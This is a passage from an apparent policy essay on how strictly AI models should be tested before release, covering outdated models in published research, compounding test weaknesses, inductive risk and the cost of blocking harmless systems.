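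If the law enforces whatever a company has promised, precise promises become risky. Anthropic's first policy set a deadline, so the company could say exactly how it had missed it. If a company promises only to retest "as appropriate", it is hard to show that a retest was late. Criteria set by a regulator reduce this problem, but only if they specify budgets, scaffolds and dates.

### Published research on outdated models

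Officials and companies may also rely on academic studies, many of which test old models. In their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor found that many abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. They also measured how far the tested models were behind the best ones available on Epoch AI's index, which combines many test scores. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, papers most often centered on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier.

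The size of the gap depends partly on assumed test dates. Few papers include the date of their tests, so the audit usually assumed they took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

Small weaknesses in a test can also add up. If nine settings, such as the model version, the prompt and the tools, each reduce performance to 90% of what it could be, and the effects multiply, the test shows

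0.9^9 ≈ 39%

of the model's potential performance. In practice a good setting can partly make up for a bad one, so this is only an illustration.

Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers with negative conclusions have larger gaps than papers with positive ones, as one might expect if outdated models were responsible for many negative findings. They could not confirm it. A model's age is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a negative finding, but a regulator who wants to apply the finding to current systems needs more evidence than most of these papers provide.

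### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes *inductive risk*.

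Applied to a model's release, the argument takes a simple form. Let P be the probability that someone could modify the model into a dangerous system. Let L be the cost of releasing the model if this is true, and D the cost of holding it back if it is false. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

P × L < (1 − P) × D, or P < D / (D + L)

If wrongly releasing a model and wrongly withholding it are equally bad, release is acceptable as long as the probability that it is a mistake is below 50%. If a wrong release is 100 times worse, that probability has to be below about 1%, and if it is 10,000 times worse, below about 0.01%. Clymer and colleagues recommend a similar rule, modeled on aviation, in which the acceptable probability falls as the possible harm gets worse.

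Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do. By this reasoning, evaluators should estimate P and leave L and D to the regulator. This division of labor is sensible, but evaluators still have to make value judgments. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists face inductive risk long before they reach a conclusion, for example when they decide whether a borderline slide of rat liver shows a tumor. Evaluators make similar choices when they stop improving the scaffold or count a nearly complete break-in as a failure. If they ignore the harm a missed danger could cause when they make these choices, the probability they report may be too low for the decision that depends on it.

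### When the demand for proof goes too far

Someone could object that these standards would block harmless systems. If the modification budget had no limit, nobody could show that any model is safe, even GPT-2. Even a reasonable test will sometimes fail to clear a harmless model. Suppose 5 of 1,000 models could be made dangerous, and a rule blocks all five along with 10% of the harmless ones. About 100 of the 105 blocked models, or 95%, would be harmless. People would lose whatever those models could have done for medicine, education or security.

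This is a strong objection to demanding proof against every possible modification, but a weaker one to a rule with a stated budget and a standard of evidence that rises with the possible harm. A small model that fails even the easiest version of a dangerous task has a large margin, so a few inexpensive tests may be enough to clear it. Whether stopping five dangerous models justifies blocking 100 harmless ones depends on L and D. It probably does if one of the five could help someone start a pandemic, but probably not if the worst result is a nuisance.

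Barnett and Thiergart make their strictest demand only of high-risk systems. They think developers cannot currently justify several of the assumptions, so the demand could stop the development of such systems altogether. Anthropic's early policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but it now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. This argument has some force for a single company, but much less against a law that also binds all its competitors.
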